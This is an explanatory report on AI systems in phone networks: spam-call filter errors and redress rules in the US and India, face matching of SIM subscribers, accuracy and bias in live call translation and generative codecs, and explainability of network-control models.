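The last row is plausible for automated calls. YouMail, which sells robocall blocking, estimated that 23% of US robocalls in August 2023 were scams, a figure cited in the consumer groups' comments to the FCC, published by EPIC. The share would be lower among all calls, which include ordinary conversations. A company that tests its filter on a sample with a lot of spam will therefore find that most flags are right, but the same filter may do much worse on ordinary traffic. Flags also become less reliable if spammers give up, because legitimate callers then make up more of the traffic.

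The errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. If most of the 9.5 million wrong flags affect clinics, schools and call centres, some organisations may struggle to reach anyone while private callers hardly notice the filter. An average false-positive rate does not show this unevenness, and an average completion rate can hide it too.

### What moving the threshold does

An operator can reduce wrong flags by raising the score a call needs to be flagged, but the filter will then miss more spam. The table uses the same billion calls, 5% of them spam, and adds two hypothetical settings of the same filter.

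| Setting | Spam caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Spam missed | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 0.1%, or 0.95 million | 10 million | 2% |
| Middle | 95% | 1%, or 9.5 million | 2.5 million | 17% |
| Aggressive | 99% | 5%, or 47.5 million | 0.5 million | 49% |

Going from the cautious to the middle setting catches another 7.5 million spam calls and flags another 8.55 million legitimate ones, a little over one for each extra spam call caught. Going from the middle to the aggressive setting catches only 2 million more spam calls and flags 38 million more legitimate ones, or 19 for each extra spam call caught. Advertising only the spam caught would make the aggressive setting look best.

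The right setting depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let *S* be the average harm from letting a spam call through, *L* the harm from blocking a legitimate call, and *p* the probability that a particular call is spam. Blocking does less expected harm than delivering the call when

*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*L* + *S*).

If losing a legitimate call is nine times as bad as receiving a spam call, the operator should block a call only when it is more than 90% sure that the call is spam. It can label calls as suspected spam at a lower probability, because a wrong label usually does less damage. Both thresholds depend on calibrated scores, meaning that about 90% of calls scored at 0.9 are spam. Fraudsters who change numbers and calling patterns can make the scores miscalibrated within weeks.

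People disagree about *S* and *L*. Most scam calls waste only a moment of the recipient's time, but some are ruinous. The median reported loss to phone fraud in the US was $1,480 in 2023, according to the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025). The consumer groups in the EPIC filing wanted operators to block every likely scam and use labels only where there was meaningful doubt, arguing that operators can judge the risk better than consumers can. Their argument is persuasive for calls that are almost certainly fraudulent, but it doesn't settle how sure an operator should be before blocking a call, and the groups acknowledge that recipients probably miss some calls they want or need.

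### What US rules give a blocked caller

Federal rules let the operator that delivers a call block it based on "reasonable analytics" without liability under the Communications Act or FCC rules. The July 2026 text in the eCFR, the government's online compilation of regulations, describes two ways to do this.

An operator may block unwanted calls if customers can opt out and have enough information to decide whether to do so. It may block calls without offering an opt-out only where a pattern of calls is highly likely to be illegal. In that case, it must use human oversight and network monitoring, decide that the pattern is highly likely to be illegal before blocking begins, and stop once it knows that the calls are likely lawful. This is workable because a person can review a pattern, though nobody could review each call in time. Neither option sets a maximum error rate.

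In return for this protection from liability, the operator has duties to callers and recipients:

- *Notice.* It must immediately send a code back towards the caller to report the block.
- *A contact point.* Its public website must show where callers can complain about wrongful blocking, and it may not charge for a complaint made in good faith.
- *Correction.* If a caller makes a credible claim and the operator agrees that the block was wrong, it must promptly stop blocking that number unless circumstances change.
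- *A list.* A subscriber can ask for the calls blocked in the previous 28 days and must receive the list within three business days.
- *Emergency calls.* The operator may not block calls to 911, and must make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency centres and government emergency numbers.

The notice has recently become more useful. Operators used to choose among several codes, and the common ones did not show who had blocked the call. One call-centre software company told the FCC it spent 10 to 20 hours tracing a single wrongful block. In February 2025 the FCC gave operators a year from the order's official publication to adopt one code, known as 603+, on internet-based networks. It includes the words "Network Blocked", a statement that analytics caused the block, and contact details for challenging it.

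Even so, the notice mainly helps organisations. A call centre can set up its equipment to read the code, and the FCC expected most high-volume callers to do so. But the order doesn't require anyone to translate the code into a message for a private caller. On older parts of the telephone network, the code may also lose the details that distinguish it from an ordinary refusal.

Two other protections are limited in scope. In the eCFR text, the requirement to give a status update within 24 hours applies to disputes "pertaining to caller ID authentication information", although the FCC describes it as applying to blocking disputes in general. A filter may block a call for reasons unrelated to that information. The list of blocked calls covers only programs that customers can opt into or out of, so the rule as worded excludes blocking that customers cannot refuse, where a list would arguably be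 most valuable.

Redress under these rules is limited to correcting the error. A clinic can get its number unblocked, for example, but gets no compensation for appointments that patients missed while it was blocked.

### Do labelled calls get the same protection?

In an order adopted in December 2020, the FCC declined to extend redress to wrongly labelled calls. It reasoned that a labelled call still reaches the recipient, who can decide whether to answer, and that the caller can usually leave a message. It added that many people ignore unknown numbers anyway, and that whether a label is wrong often depends on how much the caller and recipient each value the call. For instance, a debt collector and a debtor may disagree about whether a lawful call is a nuisance.

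Banks and other callers objected that a warning label can have much the same effect as a block, and that voicemail isn't always available. The FCC replied that this is true of any unanswered call. That reasoning works well for a dentist's reminder, which the patient can hear an hour later, but it is weaker for a bank trying to stop a fraudulent payment or a hospital trying to reach a relative.

The FCC now gives more weight to what appears on the screen. In October 2025 it proposed that operators display a verified caller name with certain calls, citing a survey in which 73% of people said they would answer if they saw a name. TNS, the company behind the survey, sells such displays, and people may not act as they say they would. Still, if the display can influence whether people answer, a warning can presumably discourage them from doing so.

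The industry has voluntarily filled part of the gap. In April 2026 the trade association USTelecom adopted *Best Practices Relating to Redress Requests* (2026), which covers call labels as well as blocks. Participating companies aim to settle ordinary requests within two business days and critical ones, such as those about medical or emergency calls, within one. They should not charge callers, require them to open an account or use the complaint to sell them other services.

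| | Call blocked by analytics | Call labelled as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Must the operator notify the caller? | Yes, by a code sent back through the network | No |
| Can the caller get an error corrected? | Yes, under federal rules | Only through voluntary industry procedures |
| How quickly? | The operator must stop promptly once it accepts the claim | Usually within two business days, as a goal and "not guarantees" |
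| Can the recipient find out? | On request, if the blocking program was optional | Yes, from the label itself |

The companies commit to reaching a conclusion on at least 95% of qualifying requests in time, a target that measures speed but not accuracy. They may also ask for the name of a business or organisation, which suits a clinic better than a private person. The analytics can restore a label later if new evidence of nuisance or fraud appears. This is sensible when a fraudster has taken over a number, but a school whose calling pattern never changes could have to complain again every winter.

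### What changed in 2026, and what nobody has counted

Most of the FCC's recent work aims to keep illegal calls off the network. Its proposals of April, May and July 2026 would make operators check their customers more thoroughly, examine the companies that pass calls to them, and file better information in a central database, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). If the proposals work, filters will have less spam to catch. The FCC has also declined, for now, to require analytics-based blocking, so operators still decide whether to use it.

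In October 2025 the FCC proposed requiring every operator that uses analytics to block calls to treat foreign origin as a factor, which could increase false positives. It also asked whether AI could help. The July 2026 text of the blocking rules contains no such requirement. Many scams come from abroad, so considering origin would probably make blocking more accurate on average. But the extra errors would fall mostly on people with family or work in other countries, such as the bus passenger whose relative rings back. A coalition of phone providers made a related point about a plan to label foreign calls, according to Mondaq's *FCC Robocall Proceeding*. The coalition said that Americans travel with their US numbers and that false warnings would teach people to distrust lawful calls.

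The most promising change for accountability is a public scorecard. On September 2, 2026, the FCC's consumer bureau asked for comment on rating phone companies by how well they protect customers from illegal robocalls. The proposed measures include the false-positive rate, the rate at which legitimate calls are mistakenly blocked. Without that measure, a scorecard would reward companies for choosing the aggressive setting in the table above. However, the plan would create no new duties. The bureau also had to ask where to find good data on wrongful blocking in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026).

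US operators have been blocking calls with analytics for years, but there appears to be no independently measured false-positive rate for any large operator's filter. The available statistics mostly describe the spam problem, and many come from companies that sell protection against it. Such estimates can differ enormously from official ones. According to the EPIC filing, Truecaller, which makes a caller-identification app, put US losses to phone scams in 2022 at more than $39 billion, while losses reported to the Federal Trade Commission came to $802 million. The official figure is surely too low because many victims never report a fraud, but a survey that extrapolates from a small number of victims can easily be too high.

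Complaints are a poor measure of how often a filter is wrong. If callers complained about one in 10,000 of the wrongly flagged calls in the example, the operator would receive 950 complaints about 9.5 million errors. The operator would do better to draw a random sample of flagged calls and establish who made each one and why. For labelled calls, it could also ask recipients whether the warning was right. To estimate the false-positive rate, it would then divide the estimated number of wrongly flagged calls by the number of legitimate calls it handled. Dividing by the number of all flagged calls would instead give the share of flags that are wrong, which indicates how far to believe a warning.

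### India's approach to AI spam flags

India's rules focus more on controlling senders and penalising operators that fail to stop spam. Since 2018, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) has required operators to register the businesses that send commercial messages and the telemarketers that carry them, along with sender names and message templates. About 280,000 businesses send messages through some 16,000 aggregators, which pass them to around 15 delivery companies connected to the operators, according to the Cellular Operators Association of India (COAI, 2026).

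India's major operators have since added AI that detects spam from live traffic. TRAI gave this as one reason for a draft amendment to its rules, which was open for comment until April 12, 2026 (Indian Infrastructure, 2026). It isn't clear whether TRAI has adopted the draft.

The operators want TRAI to rely on their AI without holding them responsible for spam. COAI asked the regulator to accept the alternative framework it had submitted on March 27, which is built on the operators' own spam-detection systems. It objected to financial penalties for failing to curb spam, arguing that operators do not write the messages or choose the recipients, and that Indian law exempts such intermediaries from liability. It would prefer the government to license the delivery companies and penalise them and the senders directly. COAI also complained that strict rules on text messages drive spam to internet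 messaging apps, which do not face comparable checks.

The argument that operators are only intermediaries is reasonable when a fraudster sends the message and the operator just carries it. It is much less convincing when the operator's model flags an innocent sender, because the operator chose the model and the threshold. Exempting operators from liability for other people's spam would not decide who is responsible for the operators' own false positives.

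Penalties also affect where a company sets its threshold. In the earlier formula, *L* was nine times *S*, so blocking made sense above 90%. If the regulator's penalties triple the operator's cost for a missed spam call, the threshold that minimises the operator's costs falls to 9 / (9 + 3), or 75%, even though the harm to the public hasn't changed. The US protection from liability also tends to lower the threshold, because it reduces operators' costs for wrongful blocks. Competition can raise it for large customers. COAI said that coercive action against commercial senders could drive them to rival operators, pressure that a single subscriber can't exert.

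Errors matter more once a flag can count towards action against a phone number. Suppose an honest subscriber makes 100 calls a month and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag. The chance of at least one false flag in the month is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so a rule that acted on a single flag would affect most honest subscribers. Requiring five flags would reduce the chance to about 0.3%, but only if the errors are independent. They aren't independent for a courier who makes short calls to strangers all day, because whatever caused the first flag will probably cause the next. Repeated flags from one model are therefore much weaker evidence than complaints from several unconnected people.

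Who should hear appeals from wrongly penalised senders is also in dispute. COAI argues that TRAI has no power to judge cases and that the provisions allowing appeals to it are therefore invalid. COAI says appeals should go to the officers and committee that the Department of Telecommunications appoints under a 2023 law. Whichever body hears an appeal would need the evidence behind the flag, which the operator holds.

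### Disconnecting a subscriber by face

The Indian government also uses face matching to find and disconnect mobile subscribers. The system checks the photographs people supply when they buy a SIM card for the same face registered under different names. Fraudsters do collect SIM cards this way, and blocking one number at a time does little to stop someone who has dozens. But a false match does more harm than a missed call, because the subscriber may lose the number on which their bank, employer and family reach them, and with it the easiest way to complain.

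Face matching on this scale has its own base-rate problem. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares one face with one stored template, while a search for duplicates may in effect compare every photograph with every other. The number of pairs among *n* photographs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. One million photographs make about 500 billion pairs, so software that wrongly matches one pair in a billion produces about 500 false matches. With 100 million photographs, the same software produces about 5 million, because there are about 10,000 times as many pairs.

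These figures are hypothetical. A match should only be the start of an inquiry. Two records that share a face, an address and a date of birth are more likely to belong to one person than two that share only a face. Twins, blurred photographs and clerical mistakes can produce convincing matches, and the software may work worse for some groups.

The number of connections cut off does not show how well such a system works, because it includes any honest subscribers along with the fraudsters. The share of matches that investigators rejected after checking documents would be more useful, as would the share of disconnected people who later got their numbers back. The second figure would still understate the errors if people found it hard to appeal. A safer procedure would warn subscribers before cutting them off and have a person compare the original documents. It would also let subscribers contest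 the match at a shop or office, since someone who has just lost their number may be unable to receive a verification code.

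## What happens when AI changes what the other person hears?

Some AI components change the contents of a call, unlike spam filters, which control whether it arrives. Live translation replaces a speaker's words with words in another language, and some newer audio software generates speech to replace parts that the network lost or heavily compressed. When these systems fail, the listener may hear a clear, natural sentence that does not match what the speaker said.

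### What operators offer in late 2026

Free, a French operator owned by iliad, began offering live translation on November 24, 2026. The service is included in the company's €29.99 monthly plan (Aubard, 2026, *Free traduit vos appels en dix langues*). During a call, the subscriber dials ## and asks aloud for one of ten languages. The software runs in Free's network, so it works on older phones, and the other person can be with any operator.

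T-Mobile's live translation service in the United States covers more than 80 languages but is still a trial. The company's technology chief announced the start of the beta in May (Saw, 2026, *T‑Mobile Live Translation and the Rise of Intelligent Connectivity*), and a commercial launch had been planned before the end of the year. In late November, T-Mobile's support page still described the service as a beta, with registration closed.

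Other European operators seem to be further behind. Deutsche Telekom presented a call assistant with live translation at a 2026 trade show, describing it as a vision of future calling (Fulde, *Deutsche Telekom reimagines phone calls with AI embedded in the network*). It isn't clear whether customers can use it yet. Vodafone and Ericsson tested translation between five languages in a realistic test network (Hesse, 2026, *Telefonate ohne Sprachbarriere*).

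Samsung, Apple and Google also offer call translation on their own phones. When the phone does the translation, the operator only carries the altered speech and probably cannot tell that it was altered.

### How an error passes from step to step

A typical translation system works in four steps:

1. *Segmentation.* The software identifies the language and decides where one thought ends and the next begins. If it cuts too early, it loses the end of the sentence.
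2. *Recognition.* A speech model turns the sound into text. It may write "fifty" for "fifteen", and the text usually keeps no trace of the speaker's hesitation or of the noise that caused the mistake.
3. *Translation.* A language model translates the text. It can sometimes repair a recognition error from context, but it can also turn a garbled phrase into a sensible sentence with the wrong meaning.
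4. *Synthesis.* A voice model reads the translation aloud, with the same assurance whether the text is right or wrong.

Suppose a German nurse says "Nehmen Sie die Tabletten heute Abend nicht", which means "Do not take the tablets this evening". The word *nicht* ("not") comes last. If the first step cuts it off, the rest is a grammatical German sentence with the opposite meaning, and every later step can work correctly and still produce the wrong instruction. T-Mobile's system waits for a complete thought before translating, which reduces this risk but lengthens the pause.

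Small error rates also compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recognition preserves the meaning of 97% of sentences, translation 97% and synthesis 99%. If the errors are independent and no step repairs another's, 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 93.1%, of sentences keep their meaning. The chance that every sentence in a 20-sentence call does so is 0.931²⁰, or about 24%. For a speaker whose accent reduces the recognition figure to 90%, that chance falls to about 5%. Most of these errors would be harmless, and people would notice many of them from context.

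Some newer models translate speech directly into speech, which avoids handing text from one model to the next. Hibiki, a French-to-English model released by the French laboratory Kyutai in 2025, also produces a written translation alongside the audio. That text could help an investigator, though it would show only the model's output, not what the speaker said.

### Why generated speech can hide a fault

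A codec is a program that compresses speech for transmission and rebuilds it at the other end. When data go missing, a conventional codec typically stretches or repeats the last sound and then fades it out. Listeners hear a buzz or a gap and ask the speaker to repeat the sentence.

A learned codec uses one neural network to reduce speech to a short series of codes and another to generate speech from them. The fewer codes it sends, the more of the sound the second network has to fill in from patterns in its training data. If the codes no longer distinguish two similar consonants, the listener may hear the wrong one clearly, without any distortion.

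Models that fill in lost speech raise the same problem, but their designers can limit it. *Improving Audio Quality in Duo with WaveNetEQ* (Barrera and Stimberg, 2020) describes a model that Google built for its Duo calling app. The model can finish a syllable but does not predict words, and it fades to silence after 120 milliseconds, so a long gap stays audible. Barrera and Stimberg ran the repaired speech through a speech recogniser and found no significant difference in word errors from the older method. That is reassuring on average, but a repair could still change the meaning of a sentence, because the difference between "can" and "can't" may last less than 120 milliseconds.

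Opus, a free codec common in internet calls, has offered a safer way to fill gaps in speech since version 1.5 in 2024. Each packet can carry a highly compressed copy of about the last second of speech, so the receiver can use information from the speaker instead of a prediction.

These examples come from internet calling. Operators' ordinary voice services still mostly use conventional codecs. However, 3GPP has studied much lower data rates for calls over distant satellites, where learned codecs are natural candidates.

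The fact that speech sounds better is poor evidence that it is accurate. In *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge*, Saijo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a contest they ran to restore damaged recordings. The overall winner did not generate speech, but listeners preferred some systems that did so wholly or partly. The performance of purely generative systems could also depend on the language.

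Semantic communication, a proposal in 6G research, would send the meaning of a message instead of an exact signal. Networks now use checksums to detect whether bits changed in transit. If a semantic system extracted the wrong meaning before transmission, every bit could arrive intact and checksums would not detect the error. Weng and Qin (2021) tested an early version for speech in *Semantic Communication Systems for Speech Transmission*. It outperformed conventional transmission in their simulations, especially over poor channels, but they mainly measured sound quality and distortion, which do not show whether a crucial word was preserved. No operator appears to sell calls that work this way.

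### Whose words come out wrong?

Researchers usually score speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words actually spoken

Word error rate counts all words equally. "Do not take the tablets this evening" has seven words, so losing either "not" or "the" gives an error rate of 14%.

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. After matching the recordings by age and gender, they found an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. They traced the gap mainly to how the systems processed sound, not to vocabulary or grammar.

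The amount of training data explains much of the difference in error rates between languages. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's Whisper model, Radford, Kim and colleagues found that the word error rate roughly halved with every 16-fold increase in a language's training data. On that trend, a language with 1/256 as much data as another would have about four times the error rate. A service that advertises 80 languages may therefore work well in some and badly in others.

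Speech recognition models can also invent text. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts of 13,140 short recordings contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and 1.2% for a comparison group. Whisper invented text more often when recordings had long silences. Of the invented passages, 38% were potentially harmful, for example because they added violence or false claims of authority. Such errors also matter in accessibility services, because a deaf person cannot check the transcript against the sound. The operator Free, for example, offers automatic call transcription to deaf, hard-of-hearing, deafblind and aphasic subscribers.

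Translation errors also affect speakers of some languages more than others. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) asked native speakers to judge Google's translations of common emergency-department instructions into seven languages. The overall meaning was kept in 94% of the Spanish translations but only 55% of the Armenian ones. In one Chinese translation, an instruction to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, became an instruction to stop eating soybeans.

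All four studies tested general models, the last one on written text. None tested a service inside a phone network, where compression, background noise and the need to respond quickly could make errors more common. But the systems they tested are several years old, and current ones should make fewer mistakes, though the gaps between groups may not have narrowed. Neither Free nor T-Mobile appears to have published error rates by accent or language.

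T-Mobile asks beta users to report translations that "sounded off or missed a dialect". These reports will catch awkward translations more easily than fluent but wrong ones. They also depend on users who don't understand what the other person said in the original language.

### A mistranslated instruction about tablets

Suppose a French tourist in Germany, a Free subscriber, takes blood thinners and has a minor operation in the morning. The tourist calls the clinic, and the nurse says the German sentence above. The system drops *nicht*, so the tourist hears an instruction in French to take the tablets this evening.

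| | What they could know during the call | What they have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | The German instruction, and that software is translating it | Notes, and a recording if the clinic makes one |
| Tourist | A fluent instruction in French | Memory, and a text-message summary if that option is on |
| Free | Its software briefly handles the speech on both sides | No recording, and no transcript once the summary has gone out |

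If the software writes the summary from the faulty transcript, the summary will repeat the error and could make matters worse by appearing to confirm it in writing.

Free tells the other person that it is translating the call. It also warns of errors, omissions and misinterpretations, and advises against relying on the service alone for medical, legal or financial matters, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Free intègre la traduction des appels téléphoniques à son réseau mobile* (2026). The advice is sensible, but a tourist who needs a clinic may have no other interpreter, and the nurse who answers may hear only that translation is on, without the warning about medical use. Martin (2026), in *Free Mobile lance Traduction Live pendant vos appels*, writes that the nurse could press 0 to object to the service, but Aubard mentions the key only for refusing the summary.

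During the call, the tourist's best protection is to repeat the instruction by asking, "So I take the tablets tonight?" The system translates this back into German, and the nurse can correct any mistake. Repetition fails only if a second error cancels the first, as when the system confuses the same two terms in both directions.

Operators have been more cautious about emergency numbers. Free excludes 112 and the French numbers for ambulance, police and fire. T-Mobile excludes 911 and the 988 crisis line, according to its *America's Best Network Unleashes Another World First* (2026). These exclusions apply only to those numbers, so an urgent call to a clinic or a pharmacy still goes through the translator.

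If emergency calls are excluded, though, a caller who shares no language with the call-taker may have to wait for a human interpreter. The supplier Mavenir is offering operators a tool that would let US 911 centres hear callers in English, according to Telecompaper's *Mavenir adds Sanas voice AI tools including language translation to MAVcore line-up*. This could be safer than letting callers switch on a consumer service, if each centre tests the tool beforehand, trains its staff to confirm addresses and symptoms, and keeps the original audio.

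### What should the listener be told, and what should anyone keep?

An announcement at the start of a call is necessary but easy to forget ten minutes later. In T-Mobile's design, each reply also begins with the other person's original voice, which fades into the background as the translation starts. This shows the listener which words came from software and lets anyone who knows a little of the language catch an obvious mistake.

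Voice cloning makes clear disclosure more important. The operator Free uses a synthetic voice unless the subscriber turns cloning on, while T-Mobile translates in the speaker's own voice. A familiar voice makes the conversation more natural, but a relative may mistake the software's wording for the speaker's own.

Disclosure should cover accuracy as well. T-Mobile promises "every word and emotion, with no censorship or editing" on its support page, but warns in the small print of its February announcement that "accuracy is not guaranteed". A warning would be more useful at the point in the call where an error is likely. If the recogniser assigns a low probability to a number, a drug name or a negation, the service could ask the speaker to repeat it. Software that repairs speech lost in transmission could limit how much it fills in and log how much of the call it generated, since announcing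 every repaired fraction of a second would be absurd.

Proving an error after the call takes more than a transcript. If the recogniser dropped *nicht*, the transcript will lack it too, and will appear to show that the nurse gave the wrong instruction. An investigator would need the original audio, the translated audio, the intermediate text and the version of the model used.

Keeping all this for every call would create an archive of medical, financial and family conversations, including the voices of people who never chose the operator. Thieves could use the recordings to blackmail people or clone their voices, and courts or police could demand access to the archive. Particle News reports that T-Mobile says it saves no recordings or transcripts and does not train models on call audio, and that analysts have pointed to the company's past data breaches. Free makes similar promises. These policies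 protect privacy well, but without recordings or transcripts, neither company could later establish what its translator got wrong.

A compromise is to let callers save particular calls. The service could ask both people for consent, send the recording to their phones and keep no speech itself, only a cryptographic fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the file. Anyone could later check a copy against the fingerprint, since changing even one bit would change the code. This would not help callers who declined to record and discovered the harm a week later. The service could offer to save the call whenever the conversation turned to medicines or money, but detecting those subjects would itself require analysing what people say.

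Operators can measure general error rates without keeping customers' calls. They could pay volunteers with different accents, languages and speech impairments to read scripted instructions over ordinary phone connections, then have bilingual reviewers check the results. The scripts should include many doses, addresses and negations, and operators should publish the number of reversed meanings separately from the number of clumsy wordings.

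## Can anyone say why the network decided as it did?

A bilingual reviewer can hear that a translation has reversed an instruction, but listening to a dropped call doesn't reveal why it dropped. If the network saved the model's inputs, engineers can estimate which of them mattered to its decision. These estimates explain much more about the model than about what went wrong in the network, and there is hardly any evidence on whether such explanations help people make better decisions.

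### Why learned control is hard to explain

Many models that control radio networks learn by reinforcement. They try actions, receive a numerical reward, and adjust to collect more reward over time. Guo (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 6G*, warned early on that engineers who relied on deep learning would be unable to explain the network's actions to one another or to the public.

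*EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) tried to explain a typical case, an xApp that divides radio capacity among three classes of traffic and picks a scheduling rule for each. Its input is ten readings of three measurements for each class, or 90 numbers in all. One neural network compresses these to nine numbers, which a second network uses to choose an action. A standard explanation method applied to the second network might identify "compressed value 4" as the most important input, which means nothing to a radio engineer. The xApp also sets capacity and scheduling rules together, so it is hard to tell which of them changed a user's speed, and its choices affect the measurements it receives next.

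The effects of an action can also appear late. An agent trained on long-term reward may accept slower service now to avoid congestion ten seconds later. How a handover looks when it happens may be a poor guide to whether it will save the call or lead the phone into a dead spot.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) notes that an explanation may have to arrive as fast as the xApp acts, in a second or less. This speed is necessary only if something will act on the explanation at once. In *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks*, Perin, Rossi and colleagues (2026) want explanations used this way, with other software reading them to detect when a model is uncertain or its data have changed. An engineer investigating yesterday's dropped call can wait for an explanation, provided the network kept the inputs, the action and the version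 of the model.

### Sharing out a score

The most common methods are forms of *feature attribution*, which divides a model's output among its inputs. One of them, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's score when it has only the inputs in *S*. The formula gives the change in the score when *i* is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs can be added one at a time.

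Suppose a handover model scores how strongly it recommends moving a phone to the next cell. It has two inputs, the load on the current cell and the strength of the next cell's signal. The score is 0 with neither input, 4 with load alone, 2 with signal alone, and 10 with both.

| Order in which the inputs appear | Change due to load | Change due to signal |
|---|---|---|
| Load, then signal | 4 − 0 = 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
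| Signal, then load | 10 − 2 = 8 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

Load receives 6 points and signal 4, for the full score of 10. Alone, load would produce 4 points and signal 2. The other 4 points come from the combination of a crowded cell and a strong neighbour, and the formula splits them equally between the two inputs. An engineer who sees only "load 6, signal 4" can't tell that the combination mattered.

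The result shows that load accounted for more of this model's score, for this phone at this moment, but not that a crowded cell caused the call to drop. The formula only divides up the score, and the call may have dropped because of a building that the model had no data about. The score "without load" is also partly artificial. The model needs a value for every input, so the software fills in a typical one, and a different choice would change the shares. Finally, the formula changes one input while holding the other fixed, which may not be possible in a real network. Moving people off a crowded cell can change the interference nearby, which changes everyone's signal quality.

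Exact calculation soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Two inputs form four sets, but 90 inputs form about 10²⁷, so SHAP estimates the shares from a sample of these sets. Fiandrino and colleagues found that SHAP took 26 hours to explain experiments with four or more users, even when it worked from the nine compressed values. Their method, which records how the measurements change after each kind of action, took 2.3 seconds.

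### Faster methods, and a device on a robot

*Integrated gradients* is usually quicker. It moves in small steps from a baseline input to the real one and adds up how sensitive the score is to each input along the way. Let *a* stand for load and *b* for signal, each running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at its real value. A model that computes 4*a* + 2*b* + 4*ab* matches the four scores above, and integrated gradients also gives load 6 and signal 4. A model that computes 4*a* + 2*b* + 4*a*³*b* matches the same four scores, so the Shapley shares stay the same, but integrated gradients gives load 7 and signal 3. Neither answer is wrong, because the two methods measure different things, so an explanation should state which method produced it.

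Some neural networks have a built-in mechanism called *attention*, which computes weights that set how much each past measurement contributes to the next stage of the calculation. Software can display these weights with almost no extra computation. Researchers disagree about whether the weights explain the output, since later stages may use the information in ways the weights don't reflect.

In *XAI-on-RAN*, Basaran and Dressler (2025) combined attention with integrated gradients in a working 5G test network in Berlin. An ordinary 5G device rode on a remote-controlled robot, with traffic in regular bursts. A neural network predicted the device's download speed from five measurements, including signal quality and the share of data blocks that arrived with errors. A separate xApp, running on the same graphics processor as the radio software, explained each prediction.

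| Method | Time for prediction and explanation |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.3 ms |
| Attention only | 5.9 ms |
| Attention with integrated gradients | 8.1 ms |
| SHAP with 16 samples (estimated) | about 20.4 ms |

The combined method's explanation took 2.8 ms. That is affordable for most xApps, though not for a scheduler that decides every millisecond.

The evidence that the explanations were useful is much weaker. Basaran and Dressler measured fidelity, meaning how closely a simple approximation built from the explanation matched the model's output for similar inputs. The combined method was more faithful than SHAP in 99% of time windows and more faithful than attention alone in 93%. They describe attention as the least faithful method, but their median differences imply that SHAP was. No engineer used the explanations. The model also forecast only the speed of one device, which is easier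 to explain than a decision that changes the network for everyone in a cell.

### What an explanation revealed about a scheduler

In *SIA*, Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) explained the decisions of three reinforcement-learning agents. One chose video quality, one scheduled seven users on a many-antenna base station, and one divided capacity among classes of traffic. The tests used recorded data and a network emulator.

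SIA first turns numbers into categories. If throughput rises from 12.3 to 15.7 Mbit/s, which is high by recent standards, and is forecast to fall, SIA records "increased, high, dropping". Each measurement has at most 45 such states. SIA counts how often the agent took each action in each state, then uses the counts to estimate which measurement best accounts for the latest action. This takes 0.65 ms, compared with 141 ms for SHAP on the same task.

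Half of the scheduling agent's reward was based on the total data carried and half on Jain's fairness index. But the designers had applied the index to all the data each user had received so far. As those totals grew, a single decision could barely change the index, which settled close to 1. The fairness half of the reward then had little influence on the agent, which favoured short-term throughput even though this caused interference between users. A list of the most important inputs would probably not have revealed this fault, because it was in the reward.

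SIA also revealed a problem with the video agent's data. The bandwidth figures extended into the future while the throughput figures stopped at the present, and the agent seemed to treat both as covering the same period. After a redesign, average video bitrate was 9% higher than for an agent without forecasts, compared with 1.8% higher before. The redesign also added forecasts of two more measurements and changed the forecasting model, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the explanation. Separately, the reward of the agent that divides capacity improved by 25% when software automatically overrode its choices, without anyone reading an explanation.

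SIA's counts describe an agent's habits. A measurement that merely rises and falls along with the real influence could still score highly.

### One dropped call, three explanations

An engineer debugging a reward and a passenger whose call has dropped need different explanations. Arana-Catania, Sonee and Khan (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement and Causal Learning for Improving Trust to 6G Stakeholders*, argue that most research on explanation ignores who the explanation is for, although operators, legal authorities and users have different goals. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), a survey, recommends that every study state who an explanation is for, what decision it supports and how the researchers checked it.

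Suppose the bus passenger's call drops at 17:42. The handover model had given a score of 10 to moving the phone from cell A to cell B, and the operator's threshold was 8. The bus then turned a corner, and an office block cut off B's signal. (All the details are invented.)

- *To the engineer:* "Model version 3.2 moved the phone from A to B at 17:42:08. Score 10, threshold 8; load on A contributed 6 and signal from B 4. With either input at its usual level, the phone would have stayed on A. B's signal collapsed 0.9 seconds later. In simulation, the call survives on A. Unresolved: whether a power change on B at 17:41 contributed."
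- *To the authority:* "Since we introduced this model in March, 4% of handovers at this corner have failed, against 0.5% across the city. Older handsets fail twice as often as new ones. Our radio operations director is responsible for the correction, which is due by 30 June. We have kept the records for this call."
- *To the passenger:* "Your call dropped because our network moved your phone to a mast whose signal didn't reach round the next corner. Your phone was not at fault. We are changing the settings there. Reply to this message if you disagree or if the dropped call caused you a loss."

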